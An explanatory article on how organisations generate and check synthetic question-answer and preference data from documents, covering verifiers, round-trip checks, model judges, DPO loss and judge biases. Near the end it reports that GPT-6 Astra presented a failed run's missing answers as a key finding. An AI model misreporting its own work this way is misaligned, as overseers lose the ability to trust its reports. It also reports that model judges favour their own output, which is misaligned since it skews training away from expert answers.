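# Synthetic training data from language models: quality control and human review

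## What synthetic training data is and where people check it

Synthetic training data are examples that a language model writes instead of a person, and that developers use to train a model. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should follow the text it has received; ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Training on artificial data is older than these systems. Researchers simulated data to make up for scarce observations as early as the 1970s, according to *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (Kapania, Ballard and colleagues, 2025). Until recently, producing such data usually required specialist knowledge and a purpose-built tool, but now a written instruction to a large language model is often enough.

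Organisations often make synthetic training data from documents. They give a model, called the generator, a source document such as a staff handbook or a technical standard, and ask it to write questions and answers about the document. They then train a second model, which may be a fresh copy of the generator, on those questions and answers.

### Question-answer pairs and preference pairs

Take an invented company, Alder Freight, with the following leave policy:

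> Employees receive 25 days of paid leave per calendar year. They may carry up to five unused days into the next year and must take them by 31 March. All other unused days lapse on 31 December. Employees who are on parental leave on 31 March have until 30 September to take the days they carried over.

A question-answer pair made from this text might have the question "By when must employees of Alder Freight take the leave they carried over from last year?" and the answer "By 31 March, or by 30 September if they are on parental leave on 31 March."

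Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset of question-and-answer pairs. For each pair, the training program computes how probable the model finds the answer after the question, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise that probability. It doesn't test whether the answer is true. The amount of data needed depends on the aim. OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100, which is enough to teach a style or format. Teaching a model the contents of an archive can take hundreds of thousands of examples.

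A preference pair contains a prompt and two answers, one of which is marked as better. Suppose an employee of Alder Freight writes in December that she has eight days of leave left and asks what will happen to them. One answer says that she can carry five days into the new year and should take the other three before 31 December. The other says not to worry, since all eight days carry over. The first answer should be marked as better. Training then makes the marked answer more probable relative to the other. Direct preference optimization, a widely used method for this, trains on the pairs without a separate scoring model.

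The rejected answer in a preference pair can be true. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* gives the example of someone asking how cold it is in San Francisco. The preferred reply gives the day's high and low, while the other says only that it is not particularly cold. Preference pairs can therefore convey judgements about tone, detail and emphasis better than a single example answer can. OpenAI recommends fine-tuning on some of the preferred answers first, then training on the pairs.

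### Why organisations make data from their own documents

*Enterprise Large Language Model Evaluation Benchmark* (2025) reports that most organisations have plenty of text but very few questions with checked answers, and that human labelling is slow, costly and hard to scale. Labelling costs the most when it requires an expert. Kapania and her co-authors interviewed 29 people, including 19 practitioners who built generative AI, at 14 American organisations between May and August 2024. One practitioner used a model to generate expert-level mathematics and science examples without recruiting mathematicians or scientists. Another compared automatic attacks on a model with manual ones, for which a security expert might spend 45 minutes on a single test case.

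Instead of training a model on a leave policy, a program could look up the relevant passage and paste it into the prompt, which is called retrieval. Retrieval is the better choice for a policy of four sentences or for text that changes often. It works less well where the model has to understand a large private system. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, reports that the software company C3 AI reached a pass rate of 11 percent on its internal coding test with retrieval alone. With agents and tools added, leading commercial models reached about 60 percent but took about two minutes per response, and C3 AI went on to train its own.

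Some practitioners interviewed by Kapania and colleagues wanted synthetic legal documents and medical records because privacy rules kept the real ones out of reach. One said their company had to delete real customer feedback after 30 days but did not have to delete a synthetic version, though practitioners acknowledged that the law on this was unclear. But a generator has to process the source document, so if an outside company runs the generator, that company receives the text. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026) raises this problem even for a project meant to remove private details from documents.

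Forlini (2026) reports in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* that Anthropic began in June 2026 to retain all chats with its most powerful models for 30 days, and that many corporate customers reacted angrily. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have stated that they do not train on enterprise data, but some companies still prefer open models, which they can download and run on machines they control. Companies that want to fine-tune a model will have fewer options anyway. OpenAI announced in a notice of 8 May 2026, on its page *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o*, that it was winding down its fine-tuning service, and eligible existing customers can start new jobs only until 6 January 2027.

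In *Wnuan*, Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) turned one enterprise's internal policies, standards and procedures into 221,294 question-answer pairs, and ran the generator, the filters and the training on local machines. Fine-tuning raised the model's share of fully or partly correct answers from 53 to 80 percent on 707 test questions about the enterprise's documents, but its average over three general tests fell from 88.6 to 84.6 percent. Because of confidentiality, the team could not publish the documents or the full test, which limits what outsiders can check.

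### Five faults

A generator can turn the leave policy into examples that look perfectly presentable and are still bad training material.

| Fault | What the generator produced | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported answer | "How much paid leave do employees of Alder Freight receive?" – "25 days, plus public holidays." | The policy contains nothing about public holidays. |
| Unanswerable question | "Can employees of Alder Freight sell unused leave back to the company?" – "No." | The policy does not cover selling leave, so neither yes nor no has any basis. |
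| Trivial question | "Do employees of Alder Freight receive leave?" – "Yes." | The answer is correct, and the model learns next to nothing from it. |
| Missing exception | "By when must employees of Alder Freight take the leave they carried over?" – "By 31 March." | The answer is false for anyone on parental leave on that date. |
| Wrong winner | The December question, with the mark on the reply that all eight days carry over. | Training makes the false reply more probable and the true one less so. |

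The answer about public holidays may well be true of the company, but it is not grounded, meaning fully supported by the source document. A reviewer who happens to work at Alder Freight could approve it from memory. Reviewers have to check answers against the document, because nobody can tell from the output alone which of the generator's additions are lucky guesses.

A question's wording can also make it unanswerable. "What is the deadline mentioned above?" is clear to someone reading the policy, but not to a model that later receives the question alone. Shi and colleagues therefore required every question to name its subject and avoid phrases such as "the above".

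The missing exception is probably the hardest of the five to catch. The policy supports every word of "By 31 March", so a quick comparison with the text reveals no error. The verifier has to read to the last sentence of the policy to notice that the answer left out the exception. Long documents make this harder. Shi and colleagues split theirs into pieces of 1,000 to 4,000 characters, with neighbouring pieces overlapping by 400. If a rule is in one piece and its exception appears three pages later, a generator working only from the first piece will leave out the exception, and a verifier reading only that piece has no way to notice the omission.

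When the wrong answer in a pair is marked as the winner, both answers may be exactly what the developer wanted in the dataset, one good and one bad, and only the mark is wrong. A reviewer can correct the mark in a second, but has to judge both answers against the policy to find the error.

### Verifiers and their two error rates

A verifier is any person, model or program that accepts or rejects generated examples. A human verifier is called a reviewer. A language model that verifies examples, or picks the better of two answers, is called a model judge. Simple programs can also verify examples, for example by discarding duplicates or answers in the wrong format.

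Two rates describe how well a verifier works. The correct-acceptance rate, φ (phi), is the share of correct examples it accepts, and the false-acceptance rate, ψ (psi), is the share of wrong examples it accepts. A perfect verifier has φ = 1 and ψ = 0, while using all the data unchecked amounts to φ = 1 and ψ = 1. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) uses these rates in a mathematical study of model collapse, the loss of quality and variety when developers train models repeatedly on model output.

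Suppose the generator writes 1,000 pairs about Alder Freight's policies and 200 of them are wrong. A reviewer who accepts 90 percent of correct pairs (φ = 0.9) and 30 percent of wrong ones (ψ = 0.3) keeps 720 correct pairs and 60 wrong ones. The share of errors falls from 20 percent to just under 8, but the reviewer also rejects 80 correct pairs. A bored reviewer who accepts half of the correct pairs and half of the wrong ones (φ = ψ = 0.5) keeps 400 correct pairs and 100 wrong ones, so the share of errors stays at 20 percent. Rejecting many pairs is therefore no evidence of careful checking, which has to be judged by the gap between φ and ψ.

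To measure either rate, someone has to establish which examples are correct. Shi and colleagues did something close to this for the model judges that graded their finished system. A domain expert, chosen for authority over the governing documents, labelled 147 of the system's answers. The judges and the expert agreed on whether an answer was acceptable in 133 cases, or 90.5 percent. A single figure for overall agreement can hide a weakness on a specific fault. The judges caught only about 66 percent of the answers in which the expert found unsupported facts, so as a filter against such answers they would have had a ψ of roughly 0.34 for that fault on that sample.

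The two rates also don't measure whether an example is worth training on. The trivial question about Alder Freight is correct, so accepting it counts in the verifier's favour. Practitioners have trouble judging an example's worth. Those whom Kapania and colleagues interviewed wanted diverse data but often settled for counting how many examples were not duplicates.

### Four points at which people can intervene

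Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, describe three stages in producing synthetic data (generation, curation and evaluation) and call for human involvement in all of them. In practice, a person can step in at four points.

People choose the source documents and the seed examples, a handful of sample pairs for the generator to imitate. At Alder Freight this means removing last year's policy from the folder and making sure at least one seed answer includes an exception. Small choices here have large effects. One practitioner in the 2024 interviews wanted test prompts about many social and cultural identities, but all the responses were about tacos. The team found that the pipeline was inserting a single example that mentioned Mexican food, which overrode other instructions.

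They can also revise the generation prompt. If examples keep omitting the exception, someone adds an instruction to state every applicable condition and exception, then runs the generator again. One new line can fix thousands of examples, far more than people could edit individually, but it can also make others worse. Practitioners told Kapania and her co-authors that reordering words or changing punctuation markedly altered quality, so the output needs to be checked again after the prompt is revised. These interviews concerned models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, and newer models may be less sensitive to such changes.

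Most people picture human review as judging single examples. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) presents a tool for testing model judges, with an optional step in which reviewers accept, edit or reject each generated item as it comes in. Several reviewers may judge the same item and decide by majority vote. Reviewing every item is hard when the dataset is large. At one minute per pair, reading the 221,294 pairs in the Wnuan project once would take one person nearly 3,700 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

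Developers therefore hand much of this judging to models. In *Learning from Generalization Patterns* (2025), a model judge scores batches of examples from 1 to 10 on several qualities, averages the scores, and sends weak batches back to the generator with comments. Averaging can let high marks for format offset a low mark for something more serious. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*, warn that scoring and filtering with a language model introduces biases specific to the model used. Developers still need human reviewers to find the bad examples that a model judge accepts.

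Finally, people can inspect a sample of the finished set. "Spot-checking" or "eyeballing" was the most common form of validation in the 2024 interviews. One practitioner looked at examples every few weeks, and a few others ran small studies with experts such as doctors. Sampling takes little work and gives an estimate of how much is wrong, but a casual sample can easily miss rare faults. If one pair in a hundred lacks an exception, a random sample of 100 pairs will contain none of the faulty ones about 37 percent of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times). Correcting the sampled pairs also leaves the rest of the set unchanged, so if a fault recurs, somebody has to go back to the documents, the seeds or the prompt.

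How much of the data people check depends on time and money, and checking tends to be a low priority. One practitioner said in 2024 that "people just don't want to do [the validation] right now". In the Wnuan project of 2026, staff wrote the 707 test questions and experts reviewed them, but the training pairs went through automatic filters. One filter scored the quality of the source texts and let a text pass whenever the scorer failed to respond. Shi and colleagues did not count how often that happened.

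## How question-answer and preference data are generated from documents

A pipeline that turns documents into training data is a series of programs and model calls, each working on the output of the one before, so mistakes in one step carry into the next. If the program that reads Alder Freight's handbook drops the last sentence of the leave policy, which contains the parental-leave exception, no later generator or judge can restore it.

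### Preparing documents and choosing passages

Programs first convert PDF files and web pages to plain text, remove page numbers and repeated footers, and discard duplicates. This processing often damages tables and footnotes, where exceptions tend to appear in technical documents.

Another program splits long documents into passages that fit into a prompt. It can cut at a fixed length, as in the Wnuan project, or where the subject changes. In *Think Less, Label Better*, Shi, Macdonald and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods at the telecom equipment maker Ericsson, in a pipeline that writes troubleshooting questions and step-by-step answers for mobile networks. Without splitting, 33.6 percent of the generated pairs passed the automatic checks. Fixed-length splitting raised that to 49.3 percent, while splitting by subject lowered it to 25.4 percent. Fixed-length splitting also made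 the questions slightly more alike.

When an archive is fairly small, the generator can process every document. *Automatic Dataset Generation for Knowledge Intensive Question Answering Tasks* (2025) describes a pipeline that did this with 11,960 technical support notes from IBM, generating up to ten questions for each.

Larger and more mixed archives need a selection step, which usually relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The similarity of two lists is measured by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have nothing in common. Ericsson's pipeline starts from a network alarm or a fault topic and fetches the three most relevant passages with a retriever called HippoRAG. HippoRAG builds a graph of the terms in the archive and the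 passages that mention them, so it can find a passage that shares few words with the alarm but is linked to it through a third term. In Alder Freight's handbook, such a link might retrieve an exception that appears three pages after its rule.

### CRAFT: from a few examples to a dataset

An organisation may know what task it wants to teach a model but have no documents for it. In CRAFT, a method from *CRAFT Your Dataset* (Ziegler, Köksal and colleagues, 2025), a person first writes a few examples. Each contains a text, an instruction or question about the text, and the output the finished model should give.

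A program computes an embedding of each whole example, so the embedding reflects both the subject and the kind of task. It then searches 383 million documents from a web crawl, English Wikipedia, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and the instruction site WikiHow. Half of the documents it selects are the closest matches to individual examples, which spreads the selection over all the examples' topics. The other half are the closest to the average of the examples' embeddings, which keeps the selection near what the examples have in common.

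To turn a retrieved web page into a training example, the program puts it in a template with three of the human-written examples, chosen at random, and a short instruction to produce something of the same form. A small open model, Mistral 7B Instruct, condenses the page to what the task needs and writes the new question and answer. If the human-written examples are biology questions with lettered options, the output will be too, so nobody has to define the task in words. The model writes in JSON, a format with labelled fields, so that a program can discard malformed examples.

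Ziegler and colleagues report that models trained on CRAFT data matched or beat general-purpose models at answering questions, and that on summaries they beat models trained on human-curated data by 46 preference points. But a format check does not test whether an answer is right, and a page from the open web may itself be wrong. An organisation can also run the method on its own machines over its own files, which it at least vouches for.

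### Writing the questions and answers

A generation prompt usually contains a passage, some seed examples and an instruction. For a leave policy, the instruction might be: "Write five questions that an employee could ask. Answer each from the passage alone, with every condition and exception. If the passage does not settle a question, write NOT STATED." The seed examples set the length, tone and difficulty, which are easier to imitate than to describe in an instruction.

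Ericsson's team wrote 50 seed questions about power faults. Three large models drafted the answers, and experts checked and corrected them. Each prompt then included three of the 50, chosen at random, so that the generator did not imitate the same few examples every time. InstructLab, an IBM and Red Hat project, took its seeds from volunteers.

The generator can write a question and its answer together or in two separate calls. The pipeline for the IBM notes used separate calls, which let the model find that the document didn't answer its own question. In that case it was supposed to reply, "There are no possible factual answers based on the given content." It reworded this reply often enough that the developers added a program to detect replies with a similar meaning and remove those pairs. A second program removed answers unrelated to the question or the document, and a third labelled answers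 that broke off in mid-sentence. This left 55,179 pairs, or 4.6 per document, including 3,509 labelled as unfinished. The human-written dataset for the same notes has 1,400 pairs, written by annotators who first trained for two weeks. In one test, where models were given the right document, training on the human pairs still produced better answers than training on the generated ones.

Ericsson used two models. A base model, trained on general text but not to follow instructions, wrote the first version of each pair. An instruction-tuned model then rewrote the pair using the three retrieved passages. Shi, Macdonald and colleagues compared this arrangement with using each model alone.

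| Generator | Pairs written | Pairs that passed the checks | Average similarity between questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 386 | 13 (3.4%) | 0.35 |
| Instruction-tuned model alone | 394 | 303 (76.9%) | 0.65 |
| Base model, then instruction-tuned model | 813 | 273 (33.6%) | 0.47 |

The base model generated questions on many different topics but answered them badly, while the instruction-tuned model generated acceptable pairs that resembled one another. When the team used both models, it had to discard two-thirds of the pairs, but the rest covered a wider range of topics. Generation took about 45 minutes and filtering another 20, so little time was lost on the discarded pairs.

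### Removing duplicates

Generators produce repetitive questions, especially when they have to write ten about one short page. Comparing the wording of examples is the remedy that takes the least compute. CRAFT discards an example if it overlaps too much with a seed or another example, as measured by the token set ratio with a threshold of 0.85.

Removing duplicate questions by comparing their wording can miss repeats and discard distinct questions. "By when must employees take the leave they carried over?" and "What is the deadline for using last year's unused days?" are the same question but share almost no words, so both stay. "By when must employees on parental leave take the leave they carried over?" is a different question, but it contains every word of the first. The usual version of the token set ratio scores such a pair as a perfect match, so a program that compared only the questions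 would discard one of them, quite possibly the one about the exception. Embeddings catch more of the reworded repeats, but they also place questions that differ in a single condition very close together.

### The round-trip check

In a round-trip check, a second model receives the passage and the question, but not the generator's answer, and writes its own answer. A program compares the two answers and keeps the question-answer pair if they agree. Alberti, Andor and colleagues at Google described the method in *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency* (2019).

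The check catches the invented public holidays in the Alder Freight example. The second model finds only the 25 days in the policy, so the two answers differ and the pair is discarded. The check also catches many unanswerable questions, if the second model is allowed to reply that the passage does not contain the answer. Trivial questions still pass, because both models answer them correctly.

The result depends heavily on how the program compares the answers. *S3-R1* (Goel, Udathu and colleagues, 2026) used the token-level F1 score, which measures shared words. The score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of words in the first answer that occur in the second, and R is the share of words in the second that occur in the first. "By 31 March" and "By 31 December" share two words out of three, for a score of 0.67. "By 31 March" and the full answer, "By 31 March, or by 30 September if they are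 on parental leave on 31 March", score only 0.32. A wrong date can therefore score higher than a missing exception. Developers can use a model judge to compare answers longer than a name or a number, but the judge's errors then affect the result.

*S3-R1* trains a model to search, using generated questions that require facts from several documents. Its developers first picked the 10,000 existing questions on which their model did worst or was most erratic. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, wrote new questions from the same documents and then answered each one twice, once from those documents and once from 40 that a simple keyword search had returned. The question was kept if the two answers agreed closely enough. This comparison shows that the search tool can find the evidence, which matters because the model in training may fetch only five documents at a time. Adding the new questions raised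 the share of test questions that the trained model solved in at least one of eight attempts from 52.1 to 60.5 percent on one test and from 44.8 to 46.0 percent on another. But because Gemini wrote the questions and both sets of answers, a flawed question could pass if Gemini misunderstood a document the same way both times.

Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 pairs are wrong and that the check accepts 90 percent of the correct ones. If the second model's mistakes are independent of the generator's, it will rarely give the same wrong answer, say in 5 percent of cases. The check then keeps 720 correct pairs and 10 wrong ones, and the share of errors falls from 20 percent to 1.4 percent. If the second model instead repeats the generator's mistake in 60 percent of cases, the check keeps 120 wrong pairs, and the share of errors is still 14 percent. The weaker check also passes more pairs, 840 compared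 with 730, so anyone who looks only at the pass rate will think its data is better.

Models can make the same mistakes even when the passage is complete. Two models with similar training may both answer that public holidays come on top of annual leave when the policy doesn't mention public holidays. Both may also answer a question about a deadline with only "31 March", because most such questions have a single date for an answer.

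### Scoring support with a model judge

A model judge can also check directly whether the passage supports the generator's answer. Ericsson's pipeline did this with four scores adapted from RAGAS, a set of measures for evaluating systems that answer questions from retrieved text.

| Score | What the judge decides | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | Do the passages support the answer fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0)? | Above 0.75 |
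| Answerability | Do the passages contain enough to answer the question (1) or not (0)? | 1 |
| Specificity | Do the alarms, counters and settings named in the question and the answer occur in the passages? (average of two scores of 0 or 1) | Above 0.75 |
| Relevancy | Does the answer address the question? (0 to 1) | Above 0.5 |

Groundedness and specificity can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so a threshold of 0.75 requires a score of 1. To score relevancy, the judge reads the answer and writes several questions that the answer could fit, and a program measures how close their embeddings are to that of the original question. This score doesn't measure whether the answer is true. The Ericsson team chose the thresholds by comparing the scores of the generated pairs with those of the 50 expert-checked seeds.

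The answer "By 31 March" would pass the answerability and relevancy checks, so only the groundedness score could catch the missing exception. A judge that reads the answer first is less likely to catch it than the second model in a round trip, because seeing a plausible answer biases the judge toward confirming it.

The retriever, both generators and the judge at Ericsson all belonged to Alibaba's Qwen3 family of open models. Qwen3-8B both rewrote the answers and scored them. The 33.6 percent in the table above is therefore the share of pairs that Qwen3-8B passed, which may differ from the share an engineer would pass. When Qwen3-8B wrote the pairs alone, it passed 76.9 percent of them. The higher rate could come from a bias towards its own output, or from an instruction-tuned model writing better answers than a base model. Another experiment, on telecom standards, gives some support to the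 latter explanation, because Qwen3-8B passed only 26.8 percent of the pairs it wrote alone. Neither experiment separates the two causes, which would require experts to read a sample of accepted and rejected pairs.

Developers often use one model to both write and grade examples because it is convenient. An NVIDIA walkthrough does this "for simplicity" and adds that a production system might use a separate judge. In *Learning from Generalization Patterns*, Amazon researchers used a Llama model to write the examples and a model from another family, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to grade them, so that the judge would not favour its own writing. A batch needed an average score of 7 out of 10 to pass, and the generator had up to three attempts to improve one that fell short. Removing the judge lowered the trained model's accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on one test and 0.3 on another, so the extra work brought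 a modest gain. A judge from another family will share fewer of the generator's biases, but both families were trained on much of the same public text.

### Checks that run something

A program can detect some errors by running the example, without relying on anyone's opinion. ServiceNow, which sells software for handling business requests, built its 2026 pipeline around such checks. According to PyTorchKR's *AutoSynthData* (2026), a Korean summary of the company's account, the pipeline finds tasks that the model in training fails but a stronger teacher model completes, and uses them to decide what to teach next. It generates new tasks that target the same weakness, runs them in a simulated office system, and keeps those that pass. As the model improves, the new tasks shift towards its remaining weaknesses.

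ServiceNow's pipeline produces tasks for an AI agent, such as changing records with the right tools in the right order, rather than question-answer pairs. Training on 2,000 examples raised the average success rate of Gemma 4, an open Google model, from 20.45 to 27.65 percent on tasks that cross several departments, and from 18.77 to 27.18 percent on IT support. ServiceNow used the same benchmark to find the model's weaknesses, pick the best trained version and measure the gain, so the gain may not carry over to other environments. The company has released the benchmark but not the pipeline's code or the training data.

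Question-answer pairs about a document such as a leave policy cannot be checked by running them, as code can, so document pipelines rely on model judges to check the content and simple rules to check the rest. SDG Hub, an open-source toolkit from the software company Red Hat, is a typical example of this approach. Red Hat's *Chapter 4. Generate synthetic data* describes a pipeline that turns enterprise documents into summaries, with at least ten recommended, then into question-answer pairs, and verifies each pair before output. Multiple summaries of one document present the same facts to the generator in different ways, but each summary may also omit an exception.

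Rule-based checks save money if they run early. Chowdhury, Zawad and Yan (2026), in *Know When To Fold 'Em*, generate mathematics and science problems in stages and stop as soon as a rule finds faulty arithmetic or a broken format. In one example, the model multiplies 3 by 60 instead of 4 by 60, and a conventional pipeline generates 875 tokens (pieces of text) for the solution before rejecting it. Across seven benchmarks, early stopping reduced the amount of generated text by 11 to 77 percent. The paper also offers a proof that early rejection introduces no bias, but the proof concerns an average over all examples, including the rejected ones, so a rule could still discard good examples with unusual formatting. Examples that pass the rules still go to a model judge and to human reviewers.

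### Making preference pairs

The question-answer pipeline also supplies prompts for preference pairs, though real questions from employees are better if the organisation is allowed to use them. To get several candidate answers, developers sample one model repeatedly with some randomness, put the question to different models, or give the passage to one model and withhold it from another.

A human reviewer can decide which answers are better. Ranking four answers gives a preference for each of the six possible pairs. Checking four long answers against a policy takes time, however, so developers often use a model judge, which either scores each answer or chooses between two.

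Developers can also create preference pairs without having to judge which answer is better. They take an answer grounded in the source document and have a model corrupt it, for example by changing 31 March to 30 April or dropping the clause about parental leave. They then label the corrupted version as the rejected answer.

Corrupting good answers to create bad ones avoids the judge's mistakes but introduces others. If the corrupted answers all come out a little shorter, the trained model can learn to prefer length and ignore the policy. The corruption can also go wrong. For *Judge Reliability Harness*, researchers at RAND had a GPT-4o model edit 16 records of AI agents at work so that they broke the rules. Human reviewers changed 14 of the edited records, but only 2 of 16 when the model was asked to make records comply. The researchers mainly blame safety training, which made the model bad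 at writing bad behaviour. Reviewers accepted the model's edits to short text answers unchanged, so a model can probably corrupt a leave answer correctly, but somebody should check a sample.

### How training uses a preference pair

Most methods that learn from preference pairs rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a score for quality and that the difference between two scores fixes how often one answer beats the other:

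P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))] = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here P is a probability, a and b are two answers to the same prompt, and r(a) and r(b) are their scores. The function exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1. If the true reply about the eight days of leave scores 1.5 and the false one scores 0.5, the true reply should win 73 percent of the time. If the scores are equal, each should win half the time. The formula cannot represent a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, although human votes sometimes form one.

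Developers used to train a separate model to estimate the scores, and then trained the language model to write answers that scored well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found a way to skip the scoring model in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). They began with the standard aim of raising the scores while charging the model a penalty, of strength β, for drifting from where it started. The best model under those terms multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Solved for r, this says that an answer's score equals β times the logarithm of how much its probability has grown, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Both answers in a pair have the same prompt, so the extra term disappears from the difference r(a) − r(b). Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the loss, the number that training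 tries to make small:

L = −log σ( β log[π(w|x) / π₀(w|x)] − β log[π(l|x) / π₀(l|x)] )

- x is the prompt, w the winning answer and l the losing one.
- π(w|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the winner after that prompt, and π(l|x) is the same for the loser.
- π₀ stands for a frozen copy of the model from before this training, so each fraction shows how far an answer's probability has moved.
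- β is a number the developer chooses, often 0.1. It sets how strongly the method holds the model to the frozen copy.
- log is the natural logarithm and σ is the function given above.

A training program averages this loss over many pairs. At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and the loss is −log σ(0) ≈ 0.69 for any pair of answers.

Long answers have tiny probabilities, so programs work with their logarithms. Suppose the frozen copy assigns the true reply about the eight days a log-probability of −40 and the false reply −35, so the false one is likelier. After some training, the model being trained assigns them −36 and −46. The true reply has gained 4 and the false one has lost 11, a difference of 15. Multiplying this by β = 0.1 gives 1.5, and the loss is −log σ(1.5) ≈ 0.20.

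Suppose the same pair has the wrong reply marked as the winner. For the same model, the difference becomes −1.5 and the loss becomes 1.70. The correction from a pair is proportional to σ(−difference), which is 0.18 for the right mark and 0.82 for the wrong one. Because the model has learned the policy, a wrong mark causes a correction about four and a half times as large as a right one, so a few wrong marks can do more damage than their number suggests.

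The loss also depends only on the gap between the two replies' changes. If the true reply had fallen from −40 to −45 and the false one from −35 to −55, the gap would again be 15 and the loss again 0.20, although the true reply would now be less probable than before training. Other replies would have become more probable instead. Fine-tuning on preferred answers first, as OpenAI recommends, makes the true reply more probable before this stage begins.

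### From human votes to AI feedback

Using a model to grade answers is a recent practice, and *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) described an influential version. The team wrote a list of principles and had a model apply them in two stages. In the first, the model answered prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, criticised its answer using one of the principles, and rewrote it. After several rounds, the team fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers.

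In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt. A judge model then chose which answer better fitted a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The team used the probabilities the judge assigned to the two options as labels, so a label could be 0.7, for example, rather than a simple choice of A or B. When the judge reasoned in writing first, its labels became too confident, and limiting them to between 0.4 and 0.6 gave better results. The team trained a scoring model on the labels. People wrote the principles and still judged answers for helpfulness, but they did not label any for harmlessness.

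UltraFeedback, a dataset by Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), applied AI feedback to general questions. It contains about 64,000 prompts from existing datasets, each with four answers from a pool of 17 models of widely varying ability. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave written reasons. Zephyr, a small open model released that year, was trained on pairs made from these scores, with the highest-scoring answer as the winner and one of the other three, drawn at random, as the loser. UltraFeedback became a standard source of preference pairs, although people who later inspected it found that some of its overall scores were wrong.

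GPT-4 judged most of those answers from its own knowledge. A judge of document-based answers can be given the source passage, which should make its factual scores more reliable, as long as the passage is complete.

Later projects adapted this method. For Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (2024), GPT-4o scored the candidate responses, and some candidates came from the model being trained, so that the pairs covered mistakes it was making. For Olmo 3 (2025), the same institute mostly left out the judge and constructed pairs at large scale, using a large model to write the preferred responses and a much smaller one from the same family to write the rejected ones. This assumes that the large model is better on average, but on a question about a specific leave policy, the small model will sometimes be right and the large one wrong.

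When a program can check the final answer, developers increasingly reward the model directly instead of using preference pairs. Goel and colleagues did this in 2026, basing half the reward on an exactly correct answer and half on the share of necessary documents the model found. Preference pairs remain useful for what no program can check, such as whether an explanation of a company's leave policy is clear to a new employee.

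### Biases of model judges

Many of a judge's mistakes are biased in the same direction, so a model trained on its preferences learns that bias. Random mistakes would matter less, because some would cancel out over many pairs.

Some language-model judges favour the answer they see first. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) by showing each judge pairs of similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65 percent of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46 percent and an early Claude model in 24 percent. The pairs were deliberately close, so these figures overstate the inconsistency on easier cases, and all three models are long out of date. The remedy still in use is to judge each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judgments, and to drop the pair or call it a tie if the verdict changes.

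Model judges can mistake length for quality. In the same study, researchers took 23 answers that contained lists and added a reworded copy of the list to each, which made the answers longer but added no information. GPT-3.5 and the Claude model each preferred the longer version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in 2. For questions about a leave policy, this bias could help for a while, since the answer that mentions the exception is usually longer. But a model trained on these preferences would then learn to write long answers whether or not there is an exception to mention.

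In *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), the RAND team tested four newer judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by changing answers in ways that should not affect their grades. They paraphrased the answers, lengthened or shortened them, or altered only blank lines, spaces and indents. On most of the benchmarks, layout changes affected the judges' grading more than wording changes did. The judges were fairly reliable on yes-or-no questions about safety but much less so when grading school essays from 1 to 6, where one judge matched the expected grade for only 40 percent of paraphrased essays. Most of these tests used only ten samples, so a single essay moves a result by ten percentage points and the ranking of the judges means little.

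In that study's experiment with agent records, two judges made different kinds of errors. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 15 of the 16 records that followed the rules but missed the violation in 5 of the 16 that broke them. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed only 2 violations but wrongly flagged 4 of the 16 good records. As a filter for training data, Claude would let through more bad examples than Gemini but discard fewer good ones.

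Models used as judges also favour their own writing. In experiments with summaries, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that the better a model was at recognising its own text, the more it preferred that text. Some of this preference may be deserved because a strong model's answers are often better, so a fair test of bias needs an independent measure of quality.

The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on its own everyday work, such as designing charts and planning research, and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that no model met that standard, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. These were long professional tasks, and the bias may be weaker for short answers, such as those about a leave policy. But the finding covers some of the strongest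 models available in November 2026, so better models have not eliminated the problem. It matters most for pairs that compare an expert's answer with a generated one. A judge with this bias would prefer the generated answer, and training on that judgment would move the next model away from the expert's.

Models can also be poor at spotting their own errors. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the same tests, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models. It allowed them too little text, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do.

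## Mathematical results on training with and without verification

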